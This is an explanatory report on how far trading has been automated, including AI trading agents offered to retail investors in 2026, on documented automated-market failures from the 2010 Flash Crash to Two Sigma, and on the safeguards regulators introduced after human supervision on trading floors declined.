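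Products that started lower generally gained more, except those at the very bottom. Between the two periods, agriculture as a whole passed the halfway mark. If it kept gaining seven points every two years, it would reach the level of currencies in about eight more years.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how many trades people supervised individually, because a trader may approve a program's order before it goes out and because they count contracts rather than actions. The speed of trading suggests that such approval was rare in the busiest markets. In S&P 500 futures, automated purchases and sales that cancelled out within a minute made up about 65 percent of large traders' volume. The equivalent figure for manual trading was about 1 percent. In Japanese yen futures, 80 percent of volume had a program on both sides, so in most trades no person chose when to buy or sell.

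The exact levels of automation depend on the counting method. A separate CFTC staff study, reported by Gizmodo, found that of eight groups of futures, only livestock was less than 70 percent automated, while Haynes and Roberts put grains and oilseeds at 55 percent. Both studies found livestock much less automated than financial products.

### Does a link to physical goods slow automation?

The table seems to support the idea that the closer a contract is to physical goods, the longer people stay involved in trading it. Haynes and Roberts also give figures for 19 of the most active individual contracts. In 2016–18, all ten contracts on physical goods were less automated than the nine financial ones. The physical contracts ranged from 52.5 percent automated (corn) to 70.2 percent (copper), and the financial contracts ranged from 70.3 percent (Eurodollars, which are bets on short-term interest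 rates) to 88.6 percent (yen).

Physical delivery does not seem to explain the differences in automation. Dairy futures settle in cash rather than by delivery, yet dairy was among the least automated groups. Gold futures can end in delivery and were 67.6 percent automated.

Trading volume doesn't explain the differences in automation any better, even though traders should have more reason to automate busy markets, where the cost of writing a program is spread over more trades. Corn was less automated than the British pound in the second period, although traders exchanged 186 million corn contracts and only 63 million in the pound, where programs accounted for 86.2 percent of volume. Across the 19 contracts, the correlation between rankings by volume and by automation is only about 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. In copper, volume fell by more than a third between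 the two periods while the automated share rose by 17 points. All 19 contracts are heavily traded, however, so volume could still explain why programs aren't used in very small markets.

Spread trades explain part of the difference between corn and the euro. A spread trade combines two or more contracts, such as buying corn for July and selling it for December, and people handle much more of this trading themselves than of ordinary trading. In S&P 500 futures, programs accounted for 77 percent of ordinary trades and 32 percent of spreads. Trades between two spread traders made up about 44 percent of corn volume but only 10 percent of euro volume. Excluding every trade that involved a spread raises the automated share to about 65 percent for corn and 88 percent for the euro, which narrows the gap from about 30 percentage points to 23.

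Much of the remaining gap comes from the largest traders. Haynes and Roberts classify an account as large on any day when it makes up at least 0.5 percent of trading in a product. The automated share of small traders' volume was similar in corn (44 percent) and S&P 500 futures (47 percent), but for large traders it was 64 percent in corn and 93 percent in the S&P. Grain merchants and food processors may explain some of this difference. They use futures to protect themselves against price changes in goods they handle, and they trade when they buy a harvest or sell a shipment, so they gain little from reacting within a millisecond.

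If that is right, trading in futures on physical goods automates more slowly because of the people who trade those goods. But corn futures are as digital as yen futures, so these data cannot show whether digital work automates before physical work. Two equally digital markets, on the same exchange and under the same regulator, can still automate years apart.

### Markets that stayed with people

Coal and electricity futures had not even moved to electronic trading. Practically all of their volume in both periods was non-electronic, which by 2018 mostly meant large trades that two parties had negotiated directly. The electronic share of biofuels trading fell slightly. These markets had few electronic orders for trading programs to interact with.

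Corporate bonds are similarly hard for programs to trade. A large company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Many of these bonds go days without a trade, so a buyer often has to ask dealers for a price. Futures on government bonds also trade digitally, but trading is concentrated in a few standard contracts, so programs have a continuous stream of prices for the same item. Programs accounted for 73 percent of volume in US Treasury futures in 2016–18.

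A conventional trading program needs messages in a standard format, but a language model can read a dealer's email and answer it. AI agents could therefore enter markets that earlier automation did not reach, including some where people still negotiate every trade.

### AI agents in trading in 2025 and 2026

At banks and investment firms, AI agents have so far mostly assisted people. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes institutions experimenting with agents to do research, analyse documents and detect unusual activity, while autonomous trading is moving from prototypes to early use. Gong considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents working as supervised assistants or carrying out trades within tight limits. This forecast is a judgement and is not based on a survey of firms.

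Individual investors can already delegate more of their trading to AI. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood let customers connect outside AI assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT, to a separate trading account. An agent can buy and sell shares without a person approving each transaction, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. It can use only the money in that account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), which quotes an executive saying that some customers were using agents to rebalance their portfolios.

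In late September Robinhood began offering ready-made trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), a Fortune report, describes a demonstration in which a user chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave it instructions in plain English, which could be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock. A user could also set up a "Loop", which checks the market every morning and trades under certain conditions, or looks for opportunities while the user sleeps. Users can limit how much an agent trades at a time, and can choose to make it ask before each trade.

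More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by then, about half a percent of the total. Robinhood told Fortune that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on its platform. If they all came from those accounts, the average was about 200 per account per day. A customer who spent ten seconds checking each one would need more than half an hour every day. The company's figure may include actions other than completed trades, so it is weak evidence about how many trades go unchecked. The share of customers who switch on confirmation would be much better evidence.

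Trading platforms are also opening to AI assistants. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants trade and make payments from a customer's account within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants. Roberts adds that the trading platforms eToro and Public let customers connect their own agents, and expects such firms to offer ready-made ones soon.

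This reverses the pattern in the futures data, where the largest traders had automated the most. Big firms already have programs that place orders faster and more cheaply than a language model, and they have risk managers to satisfy. An individual with a few hundred dollars in a separate account has less to lose and no trading desk to replace.

Robinhood (2026) promised customers "oversight over their agents 24/7", including spending controls and the ability to disable an agent instantly. These features let customers keep overall control without seeing any trade in advance. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 report that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* reports that Robinhood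 does not supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect, and holds customers responsible for monitoring their own accounts.

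## What went wrong in automated markets

Anyone who lets a program trade depends on somebody noticing a fault and stopping it in time. Seven failures between 2010 and 2025 are documented well enough to show who could see the problem, who or what ended it, what it cost and how much people could reverse. In some cases every program apparently did what its makers intended, and in others the firm had received warnings hours or even years earlier.

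### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. According to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the program had a target of selling at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster as trading volume rose, even if the increase came from other programs passing contracts back and forth.

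The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which owned the exchange, told the US Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second.

Every trader could see the falling price and the ten best price levels for both buy and sell orders. But the exchange does not publish who is trading, so other firms could not tell that a single program was doing so much of the selling. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what has happened, though programs can send new orders in that time.

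Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

According to testimony by the chair of the SEC, exchange officials agreed after the market closed to cancel trades at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40, which affected 286 securities. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 a few minutes later got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. The lasting cost of the crash fell largely on people whose sales, like the one at $17, were not cancelled.

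Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, investigated whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. Their data identified every account trading the E-mini that day and on the three days before. For each second t, they related a group's holdings y to the price p:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σβ(i)Δp(t−i) + error

Δ means the change since the previous second, and the sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. The coefficients β describe how the group's buying and selling moved with prices. The researchers then let every coefficient differ while the market was crashing. For high-frequency traders, only one of the 24 differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. The pattern did change for slower market makers.

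High-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or the days before it. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. The market had run out of buyers, but these firms were trading as they normally did, so a supervisor at one of them would probably have seen a program working as usual.

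### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a change Knight made to the router in late July.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the missed server and switched on Power Peg, which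 kept sending orders without stopping.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Many people at Knight could have seen the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders.

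Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss could well have been smaller still, because big positions are disproportionately expensive to get rid of. If each share sold pushes the price down by the same amount, the loss grows with the square of the position, so stopping after a ninth of the time would have cut the loss to one eighty-first, or less than $6 million. Both estimates assume that the position grew steadily, which is doubtful because the staff made the fault worse partway through.

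An automatic stop would have been far quicker than either. At its average pace, the router exceeded the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. If someone had connected that limit to the router beforehand, it would have prevented most of the loss without anyone watching the trades.

Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight had to sell the rest of its unwanted positions at a loss. The firm merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following July.

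Knight had already had a smaller accident of this kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds, or Treasuries, fell from 2.02 percent to 1.86 percent in about six minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m., and was back to 1.99 percent five minutes later. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so prices jumped and then fell. The Treasury market is one of the largest in the world, and investors had thought it too deep for a flash crash.

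Staff from the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other US agencies investigated, and nine months later they published *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They found no single cause. Past reactions suggested that the weak retail sales figures released at 8:30 should have moved the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. It fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes and then, an hour after the news, by another 0.16.

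Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by program, accounted for more than half of trading that day. They kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade much smaller amounts. Banks widened the gap between theirs, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. The amount available to trade at posted prices fell to about a fifth of its usual level, while volume reached six to ten times the average.

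Some traders noticed the trouble and switched from automated pricing to trading by hand or by telephone. Human oversight worked as intended in these cases. But each firm that withdraws to protect itself leaves fewer orders for everyone else, so good supervision inside firms can make the whole market less stable. The investigators could not say how much these withdrawals contributed to the trouble.

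The main electronic platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers at the time, and prices recovered without anyone halting trading. The platforms did not cancel or adjust any trades. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies gave no total for losses, as is typical when one trader's loss is another's gain.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar and then quickly regained most of the loss. The fall was orderly at first. Over about eight seconds, the pound slipped from $1.2600 to $1.2494 while traders exchanged £252 million on one platform, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*. Trading then became erratic, with few participants and large price swings.

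*Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) attributes the crash to several factors. Some traders had to sell as the price fell to protect themselves against losses on options. Others had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. It was also the middle of the night in London, so the people in charge were mostly in Asia. They were able to intervene but knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions.

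Dealers, including the big investment banks, almost stopped trading during the sterling flash crash. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used records of about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives and found that dealers' trading fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. It also found that the gap between buying and selling prices grew to 60 times its normal size. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders did most of the remaining trading, but not enough to halt the pound's fall.

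In 2016, as in 2010, an automatic safeguard paused trading in Chicago, this time in sterling futures. The 2010 pause had helped, but this one may have made matters worse, because some dealers use the futures price to set their own prices and withdrew when they could no longer see it. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), on the Bank of England's staff blog, cautions that it is hard to know how much weight to give this explanation. One difference is that E-mini futures, which were paused in 2010, trade on a single exchange, whereas currencies trade on many platforms and no one can pause them all.

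The platforms recorded different lows for the pound. Some trades took place at about $1.13, but a group of banks agreed to treat $1.18 as the day's low, according to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*, a Risk.net article. The choice affected customers with orders to buy or sell at prices between the two. No bank important to the wider financial system suffered a material loss, and the crash barely spread to other markets.

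### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's accident began when a trader in London, who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created an order worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as large as intended. In 2024, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million and described what followed the error.

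Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the basket but let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm that would have sold it gradually over the rest of the day. The trader had seen a pop-up window with 711 warnings, but it displayed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down.

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 15 minutes, and share prices fell sharply in several countries. The trader then noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup's monitoring staff had been too slow to pass on alerts about the trades. The firm lost about $48 million. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades there stand.

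A person formally approved this order before it took effect, after 711 warnings, but with almost no checking. A limit that rejected any basket above a few billion dollars would have prevented the accident even if nobody had read the warnings. The algorithm's slowness limited the damage. It had sold less than 1 percent of what it received by the time the trader stopped it, and a program built for speed might have sold much more.

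### Crypto liquidations, 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money and automatically close their positions when losses have used up most of what they put in. Suppose a customer puts in $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10 percent fall in the price would wipe out the $10,000, so the exchange sells the bitcoin shortly before the price falls that far. That sale pushes the price down a little more, which can trigger the automatic sale of another customer's bitcoin.

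After President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods on a Friday in October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. That figure is the size of the positions, not the amount traders lost. Some exchanges ran short of buyers and also closed profitable positions, as their rules allowed.

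Customers could watch this happen, but many could not add money quickly enough to save their positions. No authority could pause all the exchanges at once, and the selling ended when the weakest positions had been closed and buyers returned. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token meant to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value customers' collateral, so it closed some positions it would otherwise have left open. It later paid about $283 million in compensation, but most of the other liquidations were not reversed.

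Part of the fall was an ordinary reaction to real tariff news, and it is difficult to separate that from what the liquidation programs added. These figures also come from companies in the industry, without the account-level records that investigators had for the Flash Crash.

### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, failed to control changes to its trading models, a problem unrelated to speed. The models predict prices and determine what the firm's funds buy and sell. By March 2019, employees had recognised that people who built the models could change important settings after approval without anyone else noticing. Two Sigma did not fix this until August 2023, the SEC found in a settlement announced in January 2025.

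A researcher at Two Sigma changed the settings of 14 models that were trading with clients' money. The changes began in November 2021 and went on for about 21 months. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others earned about $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

There was plenty of time to intervene. A colleague could have compared the settings in use with the approved ones on any working day, and the firm could have switched the models off whenever it wanted. But people were mistaken about what system they were running, and someone approving trades one by one would have had no reason to object because each trade looked normal.

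Returning money was easier than in the fast accidents, because Two Sigma knew which funds had lost money and could calculate how much. It could not cancel the trades, which it had made with other investors over nearly two years.

### Sorting the causes

Most of these accidents had more than one cause, so the last column of the table is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Accident | Duration | What ended it | Main cause |
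|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 36 minutes | Automatic pause, then returning buyers | Interaction between programs |
| Knight, 2012 | About 45 minutes | The firm's staff | Weak internal checks |
| Treasuries, 2014 | 12 minutes | Prices recovered unaided | Unknown, probably interaction |
| Sterling, 2016 | Minutes, then a slow recovery | Returning buyers and dealers | Interaction |
| Citigroup, 2022 | About 15 minutes | The trader | Human error and weak checks |
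| Crypto, 2025 | Hours | Returning buyers | Interaction, after real news |
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | About 21 months | The firm | Weak internal checks |

Speed isn't listed in the last column because it didn't start any of the seven accidents, but it determined how much damage a fault could do before anyone reacted. The technician's mistake at Knight would have been harmless in a program that sent ten orders an hour.

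The three firms with weak checks had all received a warning. Knight's staff received 97 e-mails, Citigroup's trader received 711 messages, and employees at Two Sigma had identified the weakness more than two years before anyone exploited it. The firms had the information they needed but no rule that forced a person or program to act on it. Companies that use AI agents could make the same mistake, because agents can generate warnings much more easily than people can read them.

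The accidents caused by interaction were different because no firm could see the whole market. The mutual fund company knew about its own sale but not how little the high-frequency traders could absorb, and each high-frequency trader knew its own holdings but not that the selling would continue. Only the exchange could see all the orders, and in currency and crypto markets no single exchange could. Better supervision inside each firm would have done little to supply the missing information.

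### Crashes shorter than 1.5 seconds

Official investigations cover only a few large events, but much smaller ones appear to have been routine. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden price moves in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or roughly 14 per trading day across the market. The journal version of their study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), again attributes such moves to a market made up only of programs.

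Golub, Keane and Poon had given a more mundane explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined such crashes in the four most volatile months of a similar period and blamed market rules, particularly the use of intermarket sweep orders. A trader who sends one of these orders tells an exchange to fill it immediately, without checking prices elsewhere, and in return must also send orders to any other exchange showing a better price. But US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the orders behind it.

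Suppose exchange A has buyers at $20.00, $19.98, $19.96 and so on down to $19.80, each for a small number of shares. Exchange B has a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00 and another for 5,000 at $19.99. A trader with a large sweep order has to sell 100 shares on B, but can then sell the rest on A all the way down to $19.80, ignoring the buyer for 5,000 shares at $19.99. The price on A falls ten times in a row and loses 1 percent within milliseconds, which meets the definition Johnson and colleagues used.

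A single order could therefore produce one of the 18,520 events, and a person might have chosen to send it. Sweep orders could also explain why short moves follow a different statistical pattern from long ones, since a sweep takes milliseconds while a longer move usually needs many separate decisions. Golub and colleagues chose unusually turbulent months, including the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, so sweep orders may have mattered less at other times. But they could point to a specific mechanism, whereas Johnson and colleagues inferred theirs from price patterns without knowing who had traded. The count of very fast price moves is good evidence that markets often moved faster than people could react, but weak evidence that people were no longer involved.

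The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If fast programs cause crashes by crowding into the same trades, slowing them down might help. If crashes happen because the rules let one order run through an exchange while ignoring better prices elsewhere, regulators could change the rules without slowing the programs.

### Accidents that never became public

These cases do not provide an accident rate, which would require knowing how many programs were running, how many orders they sent and how many of them failed, including the failures that firms dealt with privately. Markets run largely by people also crash. US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, when people on trading floors still handled most orders, although computerised selling also played a part.

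Lists of flash crashes are not much help in judging how common they are. *Anatomy of flash events*, an industry presentation (Sinclair, 2019), lists ten events from 2010 to 2016, seven of them in roughly the last two years of that period. The apparent increase may partly reflect the fact that people had started looking for flash crashes by then. The list includes the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015, which followed a surprise decision by Switzerland's central bank, even though Sinclair describes flash events as usually having no such cause. The listed moves also range from 0.8 percent a minute for the South African rand to 9 percent a minute for sterling, so the count depends heavily on how fast a price must move to be included.

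Investigators start from a known disaster and look backwards, so warnings stand out more in official findings than they did at the time. Knight's 97 e-mails look damning now, but the SEC's order does not give the number of harmless e-mails that the same staff received on an ordinary morning. Without that number, it is hard to judge how careless the staff were. Knight also settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

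Smaller failures usually become public only by accident. The SEC described Knight's $7.5 million loss from test data while explaining a loss 60 times as large. If Citigroup's controls had blocked all $444 billion of the mistaken order instead of a little over half, the public would probably never have heard about it.

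## How supervision of trading weakened and what replaced it

Most of the safeguards that failed in these accidents do work that people on the trading floor once did. Those people had lost most of that work by the end of 2008, but regulators were still bringing replacement safeguards into force in 2021.

### Supervision on the floor

On the New York Stock Exchange, every stock had a specialist, a dealer who ran trading in it from a fixed post. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) describes the specialist as responsible for overseeing the execution of all orders, conducting auctions and keeping the market orderly. When buyers or sellers were missing, specialists had to trade with their firm's money as far as practicable. Otherwise, they could trade for themselves only if an orderly market reasonably required it.

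Floor brokers saw each customer order they carried to the trading post. Floor Officials, who were senior members of the exchange, could approve a halt in a stock when orders on one side overwhelmed the other. An order with three extra zeros had to pass through a broker and a specialist, and either would probably have questioned it. Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, acknowledged in a statement attached to the agency's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that mistyped orders and malfunctioning programs had caused disruptions that would not have occurred in the pits.

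But the specialists who supervised trading on the floor also traded for themselves. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle SEC charges that they had put their own trades ahead of customers' orders.

### What disappeared, and who decided

Brokers gradually stopped seeing orders, though nobody decided that they should. In 1976, an electronic system began carrying small orders straight to the specialist, and customers' programs later gained faster and more direct routes. By 2009, some brokers let trading firms send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name, a practice known as naked access.

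A formal decision, by contrast, ended the specialist's role. In 2006 the exchange's computers took over matching electronic orders. Specialists received an advance look at each order, but the exchange sent this information to their algorithms, so often a program examined the order instead of a person. In October 2008 the SEC approved the exchange's plan to replace specialists with "designated market makers", who would get no advance look and face no special limit on trading for their own accounts. The SEC received no comment letters on the plan. The exchange argued that information once exclusive to the floor was now available to everyone, and that it no longer made sense to hold one person responsible for every quote in a stock.

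Designated market makers still set prices by hand at the open and close, when trading resumed after a halt, and for some large trades. During the rest of the day, they had to match the best national price at least 10 percent of the time, or 5 percent (about 20 minutes a day) in heavily traded stocks. Floor Officials also kept their powers, but they had little chance to use them in a crash that lasted minutes and happened on many exchanges at once.

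### The missing record

When stocks traded on a floor, an investigator could start by asking the specialist what had happened. Once trading had spread across many electronic venues, nobody saw all of it, and the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes how hard it was to explain the Flash Crash as a result. The exchanges' records came in different formats and usually identified the broker behind an order but not the customer. When SEC staff combined the records, they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events on different venues in the right sequence.

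The staff eventually used separate data sets from four exchanges, with more than 5.3 billion records. They took nearly five months to reconstruct the lists of waiting orders for a single day, and the result covered only an estimated 90 percent of activity. The CFTC, which needed only one exchange's records, had finished a detailed analysis of E-mini futures by early July, about two months after the crash.

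In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a shared database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. It links each order to a customer and uses synchronised clocks. The SEC had wanted reports in real time but settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which is too late to help anyone stop an accident, though the data can help explain one afterwards. Brokers did not begin reporting until June 2020.

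The audit trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, about 610 billion per trading day, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was $249 million.

Regulators have responded by cutting back the database. Since September 2025 the operator no longer has to link the stages of each order by the day after the trade, so regulators normally wait five trading days for a linked history unless the SEC asks for a preliminary one. In January 2026 the SEC removed customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, which protects privacy, but investigators must now ask brokers who a customer is. In November 2026 it proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and paying for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC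 Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Waiting five days is still far better than waiting five months, although investigators then have to use the linked data to explain what happened.

### Limits, pauses and kill switches

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, ended naked access. Any broker that connects to an exchange has to check every order automatically before sending it, whether the order comes from the broker's own traders or from a customer. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year. A typical set of checks blocks an order if any of the following is true:

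- price × quantity > limit per order
- current exposure + price × quantity > credit limit
- |price − recent price| ÷ recent price > permitted deviation

Suppose a broker limits each order to $1 million and to a price within 5 percent of the last trade, which was at $50 a share. An order to buy 30,000 shares at $51 would pass the price check but fail on size, because it is worth $1.53 million. A computer can do this arithmetic in microseconds. A person uses judgement to choose the limits, and if a limit is too high, it won't block the orders it was meant to catch.

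Circuit breakers halt trading instead of blocking individual orders. The United States introduced them for the whole stock market in 1988, after the 1987 crash, but they did not trigger during the Flash Crash because the fall was not large enough. Since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has halted all US share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day.

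In June 2010, exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for single stocks, which they replaced with price bands from 2013. In most large stocks, trades generally have to stay within 5 percent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest asking price drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

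A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. US exchanges began offering kill switches more widely after Knight's accident. The switches cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before someone pressed the button.

The EU put most of these safeguards into one law, MiFID II, which took effect in January 2018. Firms must test trading algorithms before using them, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and assess their systems every year. Orders carry codes identifying the algorithm and the person responsible for it. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000.

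### How far the rules lagged

A convenient starting point for measuring the delay is October 2006, when the New York Stock Exchange opened its displayed prices to fully automated trading. European exchanges and US futures markets had moved to electronic trading earlier, so the figures probably understate the delay there.

| Safeguard | Proposed | In force | Years after October 2006 | Years after the Flash Crash |
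|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause | May 2010 | June 2010 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | July 2011 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Single-stock price bands | April 2011 | April 2013 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| MiFID II | October 2011 | January 2018 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Audit trail (brokers' reports) | May 2010 | June 2020 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| CFTC's Risk Principles | July 2020 | July 2021 | 14.8 | 11.2 |

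The delay depended heavily on how many organisations had to change their systems. A few exchanges could program a trading pause within weeks, but the audit trail needed data from every broker in the country.

Accidents only partly explain the timing of these rules. The SEC proposed the ban on naked access nearly four months before the Flash Crash, although Markets Media's *Regulation and Exchange Technology Putting Up Guardrails* describes the ban as a direct response to it. The SEC proposed the audit trail 20 days after the crash, so soon that its staff had probably already been working on the idea. The crash may have helped these rules pass without having prompted the ideas behind them.

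### Regulation Automated Trading

The longest dispute was over futures. The CFTC asked for comments on possible controls in 2013 and proposed Regulation Automated Trading in late 2015. Massad (2015) made the agency's case in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*. More than 70 percent of futures trading was automated, and about 35 percent came from traders who connected directly to the exchanges and had not registered with the CFTC. A faulty algorithm at even a small firm could cause serious trouble, so the agency wanted to be able to hold all such firms to the same standards.

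The proposal would have required risk controls at three levels: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Firms that traded by algorithm through a direct connection would have had to register, test their programs and report on their controls every year. They would also have had to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC on request.

Trading firms and exchanges objected that three levels of control would duplicate one another, that registration could apply to thousands of firms, and that detailed rules would suit some markets badly. They objected most strongly to the demand for source code, because a firm's code contains its trading strategy and anyone who obtained a copy could use it to compete with the firm.

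The agency conceded many of these points in November 2016. The revised version, described by the CFTC (2016), had two levels of control and covered only about 120 firms. To be covered, a firm had to trade an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, according to the FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association. The revision also replaced the annual reports with a simpler certification and extended the controls to orders people enter by hand on a screen. CFTC staff could see source code only with a subpoena or after a vote by the commissioners.

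Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision, arguing that access to code without a subpoena denied firms due process and that the CFTC had not promised adequate protection against its theft. Massad replied that inspecting code did not stop anyone from trading, and that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". The revision passed by two votes to one. Giancarlo became the agency's chairman the following year, and the proposal went no further.

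The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 by three votes to two. Tarbert argued that the CFTC had wrongly assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that a list of controls from 2015 would soon be out of date. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who dissented, pointed to a tenfold increase in data traffic in Eurodollar futures in 2019. The exchange had raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought the exchange had acted appropriately, but that a required limit on messages could have prevented the problem.

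In place of the regulation, the agency adopted three short principles by a vote of four to one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions, check all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The measures only have to be "reasonably designed". Commissioner Dan Berkovitz had opposed the withdrawal but supported the principles as "an incremental step" (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, 2020).

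The CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of these risks, which supports Behnam's complaint that the principles added little. Critics such as the advocacy group Better Markets said exchanges' incentives differ from the public's. An exchange wants to keep its own systems running, but it also earns fees from the firms it is supposed to restrain. The CFTC answered that it could enforce broad principles and had done so against a clearing house in 2019.

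The outcome had little effect on people's ability to stop futures trading, since exchanges already had kill switches and limits on order size and price. It did more to restrict the CFTC's ability to find out why a program had gone wrong.

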